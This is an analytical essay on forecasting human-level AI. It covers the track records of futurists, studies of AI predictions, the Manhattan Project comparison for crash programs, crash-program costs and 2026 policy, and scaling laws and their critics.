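In 1964 Isaac Asimov correctly predicted that only unmanned craft would have landed on Mars by 2014, but he also expected ground vehicles to hover a foot or two above the road. Holden Karnofsky judged Asimov's predictions impressive, Robert Heinlein's bad and Arthur C. Clarke's somewhere in between. He concluded that AI forecasts, which take much more work than these predictions did, deserve to be taken seriously. Karnofsky had an interest in that conclusion because he was then co-head of Open Philanthropy, which had produced some of the forecasts.

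The programmer Dan Luu checked the predictions of futurists from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and found that everyone he could judge had a poor record. He scored the physicist Michio Kaku at 3% accuracy, Ray Kurzweil at 7% and the business writer Patrick Dixon at 10%. Several others had made predictions too vague to score. For comparison, he added people he remembered as good predictors, including the software engineer Steve Yegge, who got about half of nine predictions right. Luu warned that choosing people from memory could bias the comparison. Most of Yegge's predictions also covered only the next five to ten years.

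The disagreement comes partly from whose predictions were graded and partly from how they were graded. Luu graded predictions as written, including their dates. Most of the science fiction writers' predictions had no clear date, so Arb usually gave them the average time span of the same author's dated predictions. Kurzweil's score ranges from 7% by Luu's grading to 86% by his own. Scores also depend on how difficult the predictions were. The economist Bryan Caplan had won all 23 of his public bets, but Luu thought he did so mostly by taking the safe side against people who had made rash claims.

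Luu's test is more relevant to when human-level AI will arrive, because a correct prediction with no date doesn't help anyone plan. However, his percentages depend on one person's grading of a small group. Karnofsky's evidence supports a weaker claim, that thoughtful people can often tell which technologies will eventually exist. This is close to what Fye and colleagues found about experts.

Luu blamed many of the failures on faith in exponential curves. Dixon noticed that phone lines were getting cheaper and predicted that homes would have a great many of them by 2005. In 1970 the writer Alvin Toffler pointed to the rising speed of travel, from 100 miles an hour in the 1880s to 18,000 in orbit, but the rise stopped soon afterward. The better predictors knew their subjects in detail and studied their own past mistakes.

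### Ninety-five predictions about AI

None of these reviews focused on human-level AI. For their 2012 study, Armstrong and Sotala used a database of 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 gave a date for something close to human level. Armstrong reduced each of those 95 to a single year, taking the midpoint if the predictor gave a range. The predictions were often fifty years apart.

Armstrong and Sotala had expected AI predictions to be poor. Psychologists have found that experts judge best when they get quick feedback, face similar problems repeatedly and can break a problem into parts. Nobody had built a human-level machine, so no forecaster had learned from seeing a prediction come true. Forecasters could have broken the problem into parts and predicted dates for nearer milestones, and some did, but surprisingly many just gave a date that felt right.

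They also distinguished "grind" from "insight". Grind is work that gets done if enough people put in enough hours, and managers are fairly good at predicting how long it takes, at least for projects they are not working on themselves. Insight needs a new idea, and there is no good way to predict when someone will have one. Their example of a problem that needs insight was the Riemann hypothesis in mathematics, which had been open since 1859. In their view, forecasters can treat AI as grind, for example by estimating when computers will match the brain's speed, only if they first show that no new insight is needed, and many had not done so.

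The most common prediction was that human-level AI would arrive 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala attributed to experts, 21 fell in this range, as did 13 of the 33 they attributed to non-experts. One explanation is that such a date is close enough to make the work seem important but too far away for the predictor to be proved wrong during their career. Another theory, that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, fit the data poorly, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

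The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala took this as a sign that newer predictions might suffer from the same errors. Their suspicion is reasonable, but the similarity is weak evidence for it. A prediction in 1960 that human-level AI was 16 to 25 years away was wrong, but the same prediction made in 2010 pointed to 2026–2035 and could still be right.

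AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) identifies two other plausible sources of bias. Optimists are more likely to enter the field, and people who predict early dates are more likely to publish them. It estimates that choosing an optimistic group moves the median date about two decades earlier, and that relying on volunteered statements moves it by less than a decade.

### The misread column

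The study's best-known finding, that experts and non-experts made nearly identical predictions, was the result of a mistake. In 2016 AI Impacts pointed out that the public spreadsheet had no column identifying experts. It did have a column for how each person had reached their date, and one of the possible entries was "expert authority". This seems to have covered both experts who gave no reasons and non-experts who relied on experts. The label appeared on exactly 62 predictions and was missing from the other 33, and Sotala agreed that the study had probably treated it as a marker of who was an expert.

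As a result, the study had counted Ben Goertzel as a non-expert and Brad Darrach, the *Life* journalist who wrote about Shakey the robot, as an expert. Kurzweil, Hans Moravec and I. J. Good each appeared in both groups, because they had argued from a model on one occasion and from intuition on another.

AI Impacts had sorted an edited version of the data by occupation, and Armstrong worked out how far ahead each group's predictions were:

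| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

People who were trying to build general intelligence gave much earlier dates than other AI researchers, and people outside these fields gave the latest. But the groups are very small. The percentages match groups of 13, 22, 15 and 8 predictions, so a single prediction could change a percentage by about 5 to 13 points. The correction shows that the groups disagreed, but not which group was right.

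### Turning an argument into a prediction

Some claims about AI have no date and seem impossible to score. In their 2014 follow-up, Armstrong and colleagues used five well-known cases to test tools for judging such claims. These were the Dartmouth proposal, Hubert Dreyfus's criticism of AI, John Searle's Chinese room, Kurzweil's 1999 book, and Stephen Omohundro's argument that advanced AIs will tend to develop certain drives.

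In 1980, John Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rule book for manipulating Chinese characters. By following the rules, the person gives sensible written answers to questions in Chinese without understanding them. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for a computer to understand anything. A machine that behaved exactly like a person would not prove him wrong, so his argument as it stands is not a prediction about what machines will do.

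The first step is to find something testable that a believer in the argument should expect. Armstrong and Sotala did this for Searle's argument in 2012. People often talk about their own consciousness, and it is presumably easier to seem conscious if you are. Someone who accepts Searle's argument should therefore expect a project based on modified human brains to produce convincing signs of consciousness sooner than one based on algorithms. The second step is to state the hidden assumptions, in this case that faking consciousness is hard. Language models have since learned to talk fluently about feelings by imitating human writing, which counts against that assumption, although there has been no comparable brain-based project. This does not refute Searle's philosophical claim, which was about understanding, not behaviour.

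Armstrong and colleagues concluded from the five cases that experts are generally overconfident, that models do better than expert judgment, and that predictions of every kind need wider margins of error.

### Plans against trends

The reviews favour trends over expert opinion for predicting dates, and they suggest that computing is unusually well suited to trend forecasting. But Moravec's later predictions of hardware dates were more accurate than his predictions of what the machines could do, so success in predicting computer speed does not imply success in predicting human-level AI.

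Armstrong and Sotala suggest testing whether a trend is robust by imagining that history had gone slightly differently and asking whether the trend would have survived. By their account, Moore's law depended mainly on a continuing market economy and the absence of major catastrophes. This makes it a fairly safe trend, though it still depends on people making and buying chips.

*Forecasting Technological Innovation* (2012) provides some evidence that forecasts should account for deliberate effort. It used past data on many technologies to test which formulas would have predicted later improvements. Formulas based on how much had been produced did better than formulas based on the passage of time. Suppose a product's cost falls by 20% each time the total number ever made doubles. Halving the cost then takes about three doublings, or roughly twelve years if the total doubles every four years.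 A program that made the total double every two years would halve the cost in about six years, but a forecast based only on time would still predict twelve. The evidence isn't conclusive, because lower prices also lead people to buy more, which raises production.

Plans are harder to score because most depend on a condition. When Kott and Perconti found a forecast that a technology would arrive if research made enough progress, they rewrote it to say simply that the technology would arrive. That made the forecasts easier to compare, but it also meant that a plan nobody funded counted as a failure. A fairer score would include only plans whose conditions were met. By that standard, the 1990 date for fusion has never been tested, but Japan's Fifth Generation project ran for its full ten years and still missed its date for machines with nearly human intelligence.

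## When a crash program can work: the Manhattan Project comparison

The Fifth Generation project had ten years of funding and a steady plan, so a crash program evidently needs more than these to succeed. In their 2020 paper *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, Levin and Maas asked how anyone could tell when AGI is "a 'Manhattan Project' away".

Levin and Maas use the term "surface area" for how readily researchers can divide a problem into parts and work on them all at once. When a problem has a small surface area, each new idea depends on the one before, so hiring thousands more scientists hardly speeds up the work. They cite the old saying that nine women cannot make a baby in one month. More money does bring faster progress on a problem with a large surface area, because separate teams can take on well-defined tasks. Levin and Maas call the period after theory has supplied a list of such tasks the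 "runway", and a government that spends heavily before then will mostly waste its money.

### No bomb by 1935

Their example is the atomic bomb. They argue that even if the US government had put 40% of the country's GDP into military uses of nuclear physics in 1932, it would probably not have had a bomb by 1935, because nobody knew what to spend the money on. James Chadwick discovered the neutron only in 1932, and chemists in Berlin did not recognise until December 1938 that uranium could split. By 1942 physicists could list the remaining jobs: separating the rare explosive form of uranium from the common one, making plutonium in reactors, learning to work both metals, and designing the explosives that would set off the bomb. Different laboratories and factories could do these jobs at the same time.

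More money might have led to the discovery of fission sooner. Enrico Fermi's group in Rome bombarded uranium with neutrons in 1934 and almost certainly split some of it without noticing. If a dozen other groups had repeated the experiment, one of them might have noticed. But the Manhattan Project took three years even with fission already discovered, so 1937 would have been an optimistic date for a bomb. Levin and Maas's example still holds, though it shows that money can buy more chances of a discovery as well as more engineering.

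The Manhattan Project's managers knew what they had to build, but they were unsure how to build it or what it would cost. According to *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (Stine, 2009), the project produced both uranium and plutonium because nobody was sure which production method would work. In 1944 scientists at Los Alamos found that plutonium from reactors would not work in the simple bomb they had planned, so they switched to a harder design. The project cost $2.2 billion between 1942 and 1946, about fifteen times an early estimate that covered the years to 1944.

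### Serial and parallel work

A simple formula illustrates why surface area matters. It is not from Levin and Maas, though computer engineers use a version of it, called Amdahl's law, to work out how much a program gains from extra processors:

time = serial part + parallel part / resources

The serial part is the number of years needed for work that people must do in order. The parallel part is the number of years that work they can share out would take with present resources. Suppose twenty years of work remain and half of it is serial. Ten times the resources would cut the total to 10 + 10/10 = 11 years. Treating all the work as parallel would give an estimate of two years.

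| Share of the work that is serial | Time with 10 times the resources | Time with 100 times the resources |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 years | 0.2 years |
| 10% | 3.8 years | 2.2 years |
| 50% | 11 years | 10.1 years |
| 90% | 18.2 years | 18.0 years |

When half the work is serial, going from ten times the resources to a hundred times saves less than a year. The researchers at AGI-09 who doubted that massive funding would help much were in effect assuming that a large share of the work toward human-level AI is serial, while believers in crash programs assume that most of it can be done in parallel.

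The formula overstates how much a large program gains from its size, because it assumes that ten times as many people do ten times as much work, which was not Cycorp's experience. It also treats the serial part as fixed, which understates what a large program can do. A funder can back several approaches to each unsolved problem and move on as soon as one works, and AI systems that do research may shorten the thinking itself. Nobody has measured the serial share for human-level AI, so the table can't supply a date, but it does show that people who disagree about a crash program need to settle how large that share is.

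### What crash programs cost

According to Stine's figures, the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program each cost about 0.4% of US GDP in their most expensive year. Levin and Maas calculated that the same share of US GDP in 2020 would be about $80 billion a year, and compared that figure with other large projects.

| Project | Average cost per year | Length |
|---|---|---|
| LIGO, a detector of gravitational waves | Under $33 million | 19 years |
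| Human Genome Project | $400 million | 13 years |
| Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator | $475 million | About 10 years |
| ITER, an experimental fusion reactor | Just under $2 billion | 12 years |
| International Space Station | $11–15 billion | 10 years |
| F-35 fighter aircraft | $16 billion | 60 years |

They attribute the gap to urgency. Governments spend at the Manhattan level only when they think a rival might get there first, and finding gravitational waves did not seem urgent in that way. But the gap also depends partly on the choice of measure. The $80 billion is a peak year scaled up to a much larger economy, while the table gives averages in ordinary dollars. Stine's average for the Manhattan Project, adjusted only for inflation, is $4 billion a year in 2008 dollars, which is two or three times the cost of ITER and well below that of the space station. Share of GDP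 shows how much a country was prepared to give up, but inflation-adjusted dollars are a better guide to how much work the money bought.

### Three scenarios and a test

Levin and Maas described three possible situations for AGI. In the one they thought most likely, a runway would eventually appear, but researchers still had basic discoveries to make first. In the second, the field was already on the runway in 2020 without knowing it, because larger versions of systems like GPT-3 would be enough to reach AGI. In the third, no runway would ever appear. A single late discovery might turn existing machines into an AGI almost at once, so a large engineering program would never have been much use.

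They thought the last case unlikely because the most comparable projects, including the atomic bomb, the moon landing and the sequencing of the human genome, were all large engineering efforts. That is weak evidence, since they chose their examples from megaprojects. A list of important inventions would include the transistor, which came from a small group at Bell Laboratories.

To choose between the other two, Levin and Maas looked at how informed people were spending their money. In 2020 no AI laboratory had a budget of even a few billion dollars a year, although Amazon, Alphabet, Intel, Microsoft and Apple each had more than $10 billion a year for research and development. If any laboratory could have made a convincing case that a sprint could achieve AGI, one of these companies would presumably have paid for it. None had, so Levin and Maas concluded that the runway probably still lay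 ahead. They added that if a laboratory suddenly sought and attracted far more money, this would suggest that it had found useful ways to spend it.

The same test has the opposite result in 2026. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) adds up the capital spending that five American companies plan for the year.

| Company | Planned capital spending, 2026 |
|---|---|
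| Amazon | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | Up to $205 billion |
| Microsoft | About $170 billion |
| Meta | Up to $145 billion |
| SpaceX, which includes xAI | Up to $88 billion |
| Total | Up to $828 billion |

The total is about ten times the $80 billion that Levin and Maas took as the cost of a Manhattan-sized effort, a sum they thought "effectively beyond the means of the private sector". It covers data centres, chips and other infrastructure, and not all of it is for AI, since Amazon also builds warehouses and SpaceX builds rockets. Much of the computing power will serve existing customers instead of training new models, but even a tenth of the total would match their figure.

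Spending on this scale shows that the companies believe in AI, but they could be wrong, and they may not believe that AGI is near. A data centre can pay for itself by running coding assistants and search engines that fall well short of human level. Companies also spend because their competitors do. In the late 1990s, telecommunications firms each expected a share of the same growth, and together they laid far more optical fibre than anyone needed for years. Levin and Maas thought DARPA had wrongly believed it was on the runway when it began Strategic Computing.

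An example with invented numbers shows how much the spending should change someone's mind. Suppose you thought there was a 20% chance that the field was close enough to AGI for a crash program to work. You also thought there was a 90% chance that companies would spend this much if it was, and a 45% chance if it wasn't, because ordinary AI products would justify the cost. Seeing the spending would then raise your estimate from 20% to about 33%. If you thought the spending would make no sense without AGI, and lowered the 45% to 10%, your estimate would rise to about 69% instead.

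Investors have doubts too. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, four of the five companies spent more in the third quarter of 2026 than their operations brought in, and on 30 October the companies in the Nasdaq 100 share index lost over $1 trillion in value, partly because of worries about AI spending and a poor forecast from the chipmaker Intel. But investors were asking whether the data centres would make a profit, and a company could reach human-level AI and still lose money on it.

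In 2020 a laboratory might not have known how to spend $100 billion, but in 2026 several do. Their budgets show that they are working on a problem with a large surface area, meaning one that many people can work on in parallel. That problem is human-level AI only if scaling has supplied the missing theory. If it has, the field was already ready for a crash program in 2020, even though the lack of large budgets suggested otherwise.

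### The Commission's proposal

On 19 November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created to study the security effects of trade with China, recommended that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. This was the first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress*, and all twelve commissioners voted for the report as a whole. The Commission wanted the government to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. It also wanted AI equipment to get a "DX rating", the highest priority in the US system for defence orders, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders before others.

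The Commission defined AGI as a system that is at least as good as people in every area of thought and "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", a far stricter standard than matching a typical adult. Its recommendation lists no research problems, and Tong noted in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* that the Commission gave no specific investment strategy.

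Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who put the idea forward, defended it the following February in an interview for Axios' *US-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025). He said that the Manhattan Project and Apollo had also worked through contracts with industry, and that the Commission had left the details to the executive branch. His main argument was that the United States should be first to AGI and should assume that China's progress might surprise it at any time. Asked about the danger of losing control of AGI, he acknowledged risks along the way but said he would rather the US government had it than the Chinese government.

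Kuiken's argument gives a reason to want AGI quickly but no reason to think a program could deliver it. Levin and Maas had foreseen this kind of reasoning. Once one government thinks a crash program might work, it will suspect its rival thinks so too, and each may start before either is sure the science is ready. Levin and Maas warned that such a race could tempt governments to neglect safety. Because a government may start before the science is ready, its program is an even less reliable sign of readiness than a company's budget.

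### Is the science missing?

Kristinn Thórisson, an AI researcher in Iceland, harshly criticizes the proposal in *Laughable Madness*. He argues that the Manhattan Project rested on a physical theory that many scientists had tested, and that nothing comparable exists for intelligence. He compares a crash program for AGI in 2024 to one for alchemy in the 1100s, when alchemists had impressive equipment but no theory of matter, so they could not know that their methods would never make gold. He adds that artificial neural networks took about seventy years to become useful after Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts published their model of the nerve cell in 1943. He expects a rushed program to produce unreliable technology and an arms race.

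Martin and Halina had made a similar case in 2019 in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*. The bomb's designers could draw on about fifty years of atomic and nuclear physics and had to do very little new physics. The project also had an unusual supply of experts, because many of Europe's best physicists had fled to America in the 1930s. The war made it possible to put them to work on one goal in secret, whereas AI researchers work for competing companies.

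A good reply to the alchemy comparison is that engineers can improve a machine without a theory of how it works if they can measure their progress. They built steam engines for more than a century before anyone worked out the theory of heat that explains them, and they could measure, for example, how much water an engine pumped for each bushel of coal. Alchemists had no such measure, because a better recipe did not yield slightly more gold. Like the engine builders, AI developers can measure progress, by checking whether a new model makes fewer errors than the last. Also, during much of the seventy years that Thórisson counts, computers were too slow to train large networks, and money can shorten that kind of delay.

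His description of AI has also aged badly. He wrote that AI had made no progress on intelligence since 1983, and that the systems of 2024 did nothing that could count as thinking. Within two years, AI systems were proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. He could fairly answer that a model that stops learning once it is released still lacks a child's ability to keep learning.

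The reply leaves one part of Thórisson's objection unanswered. Early steam engine builders could improve their engines, but without a theory they could not calculate the best performance any engine could reach. Likewise, AI developers without a theory of intelligence may keep making progress but still be unable to estimate how much work is left. A crash program needs that estimate to set its budget and deadline.

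### How would anyone know it had worked?

After the first atomic test, in New Mexico in July 1945, everyone at the Manhattan Project knew they had succeeded. Martin and Halina point out that AGI has no equivalent test, because researchers do not agree on what would count as general intelligence even in animals. The Commission's definition makes success even harder to confirm, since no program could test a machine on every task.

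Stine's comparison shows how an unclear goal can hurt a research program. After the oil crisis of 1973, the US government began a program of energy research that had cost $118 billion by 2008, in 2008 dollars. That is more than Apollo's $98 billion and five times the cost of the Manhattan Project, but the results have generally disappointed people, partly because the researchers had to make energy secure, cheap and clean at once, and these aims sometimes conflicted. The energy program was also spread over 35 years and never took more than about 0.1% of GDP, so its goals were not the only difference from Apollo and the Manhattan Project.

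The government was the only buyer of bombs and moon rockets and could accept whatever worked, whereas new energy technologies had to compete with cheap fuel. AI developers also sell to the public, but they have found paying customers for each partial success, which energy researchers often failed to do.

A government could make up for the lack of a test for AGI by choosing one, just as the United States chose to land on the moon because it wanted to show that it led in space. A contract for AGI could name the test and an independent examiner. Some advocates of a crash program have named more modest goals. Martin and Halina quote Ron Brachman, who once directed DARPA's research on cognitive systems, as saying that it would probably take a Manhattan Project to build an AI with "the competence of a three-year old". Existing tests of child development could check for that competence.

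A program with a fixed test might still build a machine that passes the test and does little else. Nobody could have faked an atomic explosion, but language models have passed children's reasoning tests by recognising the usual answers. An examiner would need to keep the tasks secret and change them often. Levin and Maas count a clear goal among the conditions for a runway, so this problem is less an objection to their theory than a reason to think the Commission's proposal did not yet have a clear enough goal.

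### What a national project could buy

For Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, Berg and Ho calculated how much training compute a US national project could assemble (*How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, July 2025). They assumed that the government would start the project, pool the companies' chips, and spend about $244 billion a year for three years. They also assumed that chips would improve by 30% a year and that 20% of the money would go on other things. Under these assumptions, they found that the project could carry out about 1.2 × 10^29 operations in a 100-day training run.

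The $244 billion is 0.8% of GDP, the peak share they give for NASA in the Apollo years. At the Manhattan Project's 0.4%, or about $122 billion a year, the same method gives half as much computing. They also estimated the total from Nvidia's expected chip sales in the United States, equivalent to 27 million H100 processors, and got about 3 × 10^29 operations. Based on both results, they settled on 2 × 10^29 operations by the end of 2027. This is 10,000 times the training compute of GPT-4 and about two years ahead of the existing trend.

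A shortage of electricity would not necessarily stop the project. The chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average, but power companies already planned to add 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity in 2027. The government could use its emergency powers to give the project priority.

Berg and Ho estimated how large a training run could be, not what the resulting model could do. Their figure is 200,000 times Cotra's lowest anchor for training a human-level machine, and her highest anchor is about 500 billion times their figure. They also found that some of the work has to be done in sequence, however much money is available. Developers normally do a series of smaller test runs before attempting a new scale, and these take time. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer and needed much more human effort than expected, perhaps partly for this reason.

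By 2026 the five companies were planning to spend more than three times what Berg and Ho had assumed for the whole nation, so government money would add less than it would have a year earlier. A government could still pool the country's AI chips under one organisation, which Berg and Ho estimated would give the largest project four or five times as much computing power and move the trend forward by about a year. But pooling would leave fewer independent teams, and those teams are the most likely to find what is missing if the current approach turns out to lack something.

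### What governments had done by late 2026

The US government has borrowed the comparison for a program with a different goal, using AI to speed up research. On 24 November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission with an executive order that called for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project" (White House, 2025). The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025) describes the aim as doubling the productivity of American science. *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026) reported that federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion to 278 projects by July 2026. That is about 4% of what the US would spend in a single year at the Manhattan Project's share of GDP.

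Officials did adopt the language of a race. The government's website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* says the country is in a race for "Super Intelligence" and intends to win it, though the administration uses the phrase for AI in general, including lessons for schoolchildren. In September the White House announced an accord with AI companies. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) noted that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with the companies instead of regulating them. In October, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reported that the director of national intelligence would lead a new group including the vice president and the treasury secretary. None of these steps pooled the companies' computers or gave them a common research plan.

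Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (*IV. The Project*) that around 2026 or 2027 frightened officials would be asking whether the country needed an AGI Manhattan Project. The Commission raised the question earlier. By late 2026 the government was treating AI as a matter of national security, but it had left building AGI to private companies.

The Commission's later work complicates the idea of a race to AGI. Its 2025 report urged Congress to create a national quantum technology initiative, according to Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025). The USCC staff paper *Two Loops* (2026) describes a Chinese strategy of releasing open models and using them across the country's factories, where they generate industrial data that competitors lack. China could gain a great deal this way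 without being first to AGI, and an American crash program would do little to prevent it.

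## Scaling: a trend that a research program can plan on

AI companies were willing to commit so much money to computing because they had a formula linking their inputs to a measurable result, which Japan's Fifth Generation project lacked. In 2020 the physicist Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trained language models of many sizes and found that the models' prediction error fell along a smooth curve as training compute grew. Forecasters could extend this curve to later years, and a laboratory could use it to decide what to build next, much as chipmakers had planned around Moore's law.

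### The scaling law

A language model gives a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that might come next in a text. Its error on one word is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that actually followed. A probability of 50% gives an error of 0.69, and a probability of 10% gives 2.30. Researchers average this over text the model has not seen and call the result the loss. The scaling law is:

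L = E + A/C^b

L is the loss and C is the training compute. E is the unavoidable error, which remains because the preceding text doesn't fully determine a writer's next word. Researchers find A and b by fitting the curve to real training runs. The exponent b determines how quickly the avoidable part of the error, A/C^b, shrinks as compute grows.

Suppose E is 1.7, the avoidable error is 0.25 and b is 0.15, close to the values DeepMind published in 2022. Using ten times the compute then divides the avoidable error by 10^0.15, or about 1.41.

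| Training compute | Avoidable error | Total loss | Typical probability given to the right word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 0.250 | 1.950 | 14.2% |
| 10 times | 0.177 | 1.877 | 15.3% |
| 100 times | 0.125 | 1.825 | 16.1% |
| 1,000 times | 0.089 | 1.789 | 16.7% |

Using ten times as much compute removes 29% of the avoidable error but lowers the total error by less than 4%. Halving the avoidable error takes about a hundred times as much compute. These gains are small for the compute required, but they are steady, so a company can budget for them.

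The curve also depends on how well people train the models. Kaplan's group had advised developers to use most of any extra compute to make models larger, and developers followed this advice for two years. In 2022 DeepMind trained more than 400 models and concluded that the amount of training text should grow as fast as the model. To test this, it built Chinchilla, which had a quarter as many adjustable values as DeepMind's earlier Gopher and learned from over four times as much text. Chinchilla used about the same compute as Gopher and did better, which showed that Kaplan's group had accurately measured an inefficient way of training.

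### Predicting GPT-4

The best-known test of the law came with GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. According to OpenAI's technical report, its researchers trained a series of small models by the same method, each with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. They measured each model's loss on OpenAI's own code, which they had kept out of the training data, and fitted a curve of the same form as the one above. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, they extended the curve to predict its final loss, without using any partial results from the run, and the prediction was very accurate.

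A developer who can do this knows roughly what loss an expensive run will reach before paying for most of it. If the loss rises above the curve partway through, something has probably gone wrong. The planners of the Human Brain Project had no such check, because they could not predict from a simulation of 31,000 cells how 86 billion would behave.

OpenAI published the forecast only after the model was finished, and it had an obvious interest in reporting a success. But the company later spent far more on training, so it presumably trusted the method.

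### From error to ability

The scaling law predicts a model's loss, but it has no term for the abilities customers want, such as answering questions or fixing software.

Part of the difficulty is that a test score can seem to jump while the accuracy beneath it rises smoothly. Suppose a problem has a ten-digit answer and a model must get every digit right. If its accuracy on each digit is 60%, and its errors are independent, it gets the whole answer right 0.6% of the time. At 90% per digit it succeeds 35% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 90% of the time. Researchers at Stanford argued in 2023 that many apparently sudden abilities of language models were of this kind. A forecaster who measures accuracy on each digit can predict the jump, but only if they already know which skill to measure.

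OpenAI predicted, with some success, how often GPT-4 would solve a set of short programming problems from the results of models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. Other abilities changed less regularly with scale. One task gave the odds and outcome of a bet and asked whether the bet had been wise. Larger models had been doing worse than small ones because they judged the bet by its outcome, but GPT-4 reversed the trend and got nearly all the questions right.

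The loss can also fail to reflect most of the progress, as it did for later models. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Perplexity is another way of expressing the loss. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that the loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later and was far more capable. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. Developers had improved what they did with a model after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text.

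Pachocki's post suggests a link between loss and ability. According to the summary in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-4's loss was about 0.91, a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics, and OpenAI expects further "transformative capabilities" at 0.68 to 0.70. These losses were measured on OpenAI's code, so they are not comparable with those in the table above. The link between loss and mathematical ability was found only afterwards. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned about the dangers of AI, remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. OpenAI's forecast for 0.68 to 0.70 doesn't name an ability either, so it will be hard to score.

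### What the laboratories planned and what they found

DeepMind and OpenAI were both deliberate programs aimed at human-level AI or something beyond it. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to "solve intelligence" and then use it to solve everything else. Hassabis has likened the company to the Apollo program and said its founders expected the work to take about twenty years. OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory, and its mission, according to its 2018 charter, is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity.

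Their early plans did not put language models at the centre. DeepMind worked mainly on programs that learn games by trial and error, on the theory that this learning would carry over to the real world. OpenAI's technical goals in 2016 included a household robot, a single program to play many games, and a program to understand ordinary language. OpenAI later taught a robot hand to handle a Rubik's cube, then closed its robotics team.

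OpenAI's main method started as a side result. In 2017 Alec Radford and two colleagues trained a network to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. They found that one unit tracked whether a review was favourable, although they had not trained the network to recognise favourable reviews. Training it to predict text had also taught it something about meaning. That summer Google researchers who wanted better machine translation published the transformer, a network design that trains efficiently on many chips at once. Radford's group combined the two ideas in the first GPT model in 2018. By 2020 GPT-3 could do new tasks after seeing a few examples in its instructions, although its developers had not specifically trained it to learn this way.

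Once the direction was clear, developers could use the scaling law to plan how large a model to build and how much text to collect, and much of the remaining work was what Armstrong and Sotala call grind. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with each year's published methods and each year's public collections of text. Between 2019 and 2025, better text cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better model designs and training methods cut it by a factor of 3.7. Their runs used at most 10^19 operations, about two million times fewer than GPT-4, so the balance may be different in the largest models. If it isn't, the grind of finding and filtering text has contributed more than the model designs that get most of the attention.

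So the laboratories planned the goal and the growth in size, but found the method while trying other things. This is closer to Goertzel's proposal for a hundred teams than to a crash program with a fixed design.

### The case that scaling is not enough

Many researchers doubt that scaling will lead to human-level AI. In March 2025, a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading scientific society in the field, published a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. When asked whether scaling up current approaches would produce AGI, 76% said it was unlikely or very unlikely. The question did not specify what counted as scaling a current approach and what counted as adding a new one, so two people who expected the same research to succeed could have answered differently. The question also did not cover when AGI would arrive, so someone who answered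 "unlikely" might still have expected it soon by another route.

Four well-known critics have given more specific reasons. Yann LeCun, who wants machines to learn a model of the world from video, argues that errors accumulate when a model writes one word after another. If each word has a probability e of taking the answer off course, and the model can never recover, the chance that an n-word answer stays correct is (1 − e)^n. With a 1% error rate and 1,000 words, that is about one in 23,000. The arithmetic is right, but the assumption that a model cannot recover has turned out to be wrong. Current models often notice a mistake, go back and try something else.

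Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, argued in a 2019 essay that general methods that exploit more computing power eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge. Supporters of scaling like to cite the essay, but in a 2025 interview Sutton called language models a dead end. He said they learn what a person would say, not what will happen if they act, so they have no goal against which to judge an action. He also objected that they stop learning when their developers release them, whereas an animal learns all its life. Training on problems with checkable answers meets part of his objection by giving a model a goal, but it does not let the model keep learning after release.

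François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, defines intelligence as how efficiently someone acquires new skills, not how many they already have. By this definition, a model could learn many skills from enough text without being good at learning new ones. He designed each puzzle to use a rule the player has not seen before, and for five years the results supported his distinction. Developers increased training compute thousands of times, yet GPT-4o solved only about 5% of the first set in 2024. That December, OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% using a very large amount of compute. Chollet called this a genuine breakthrough and attributed it to a new method, not to size. He then helped produce harder sets, including ARC-AGI-3, on which GPT-6 Astra did well in 2026.

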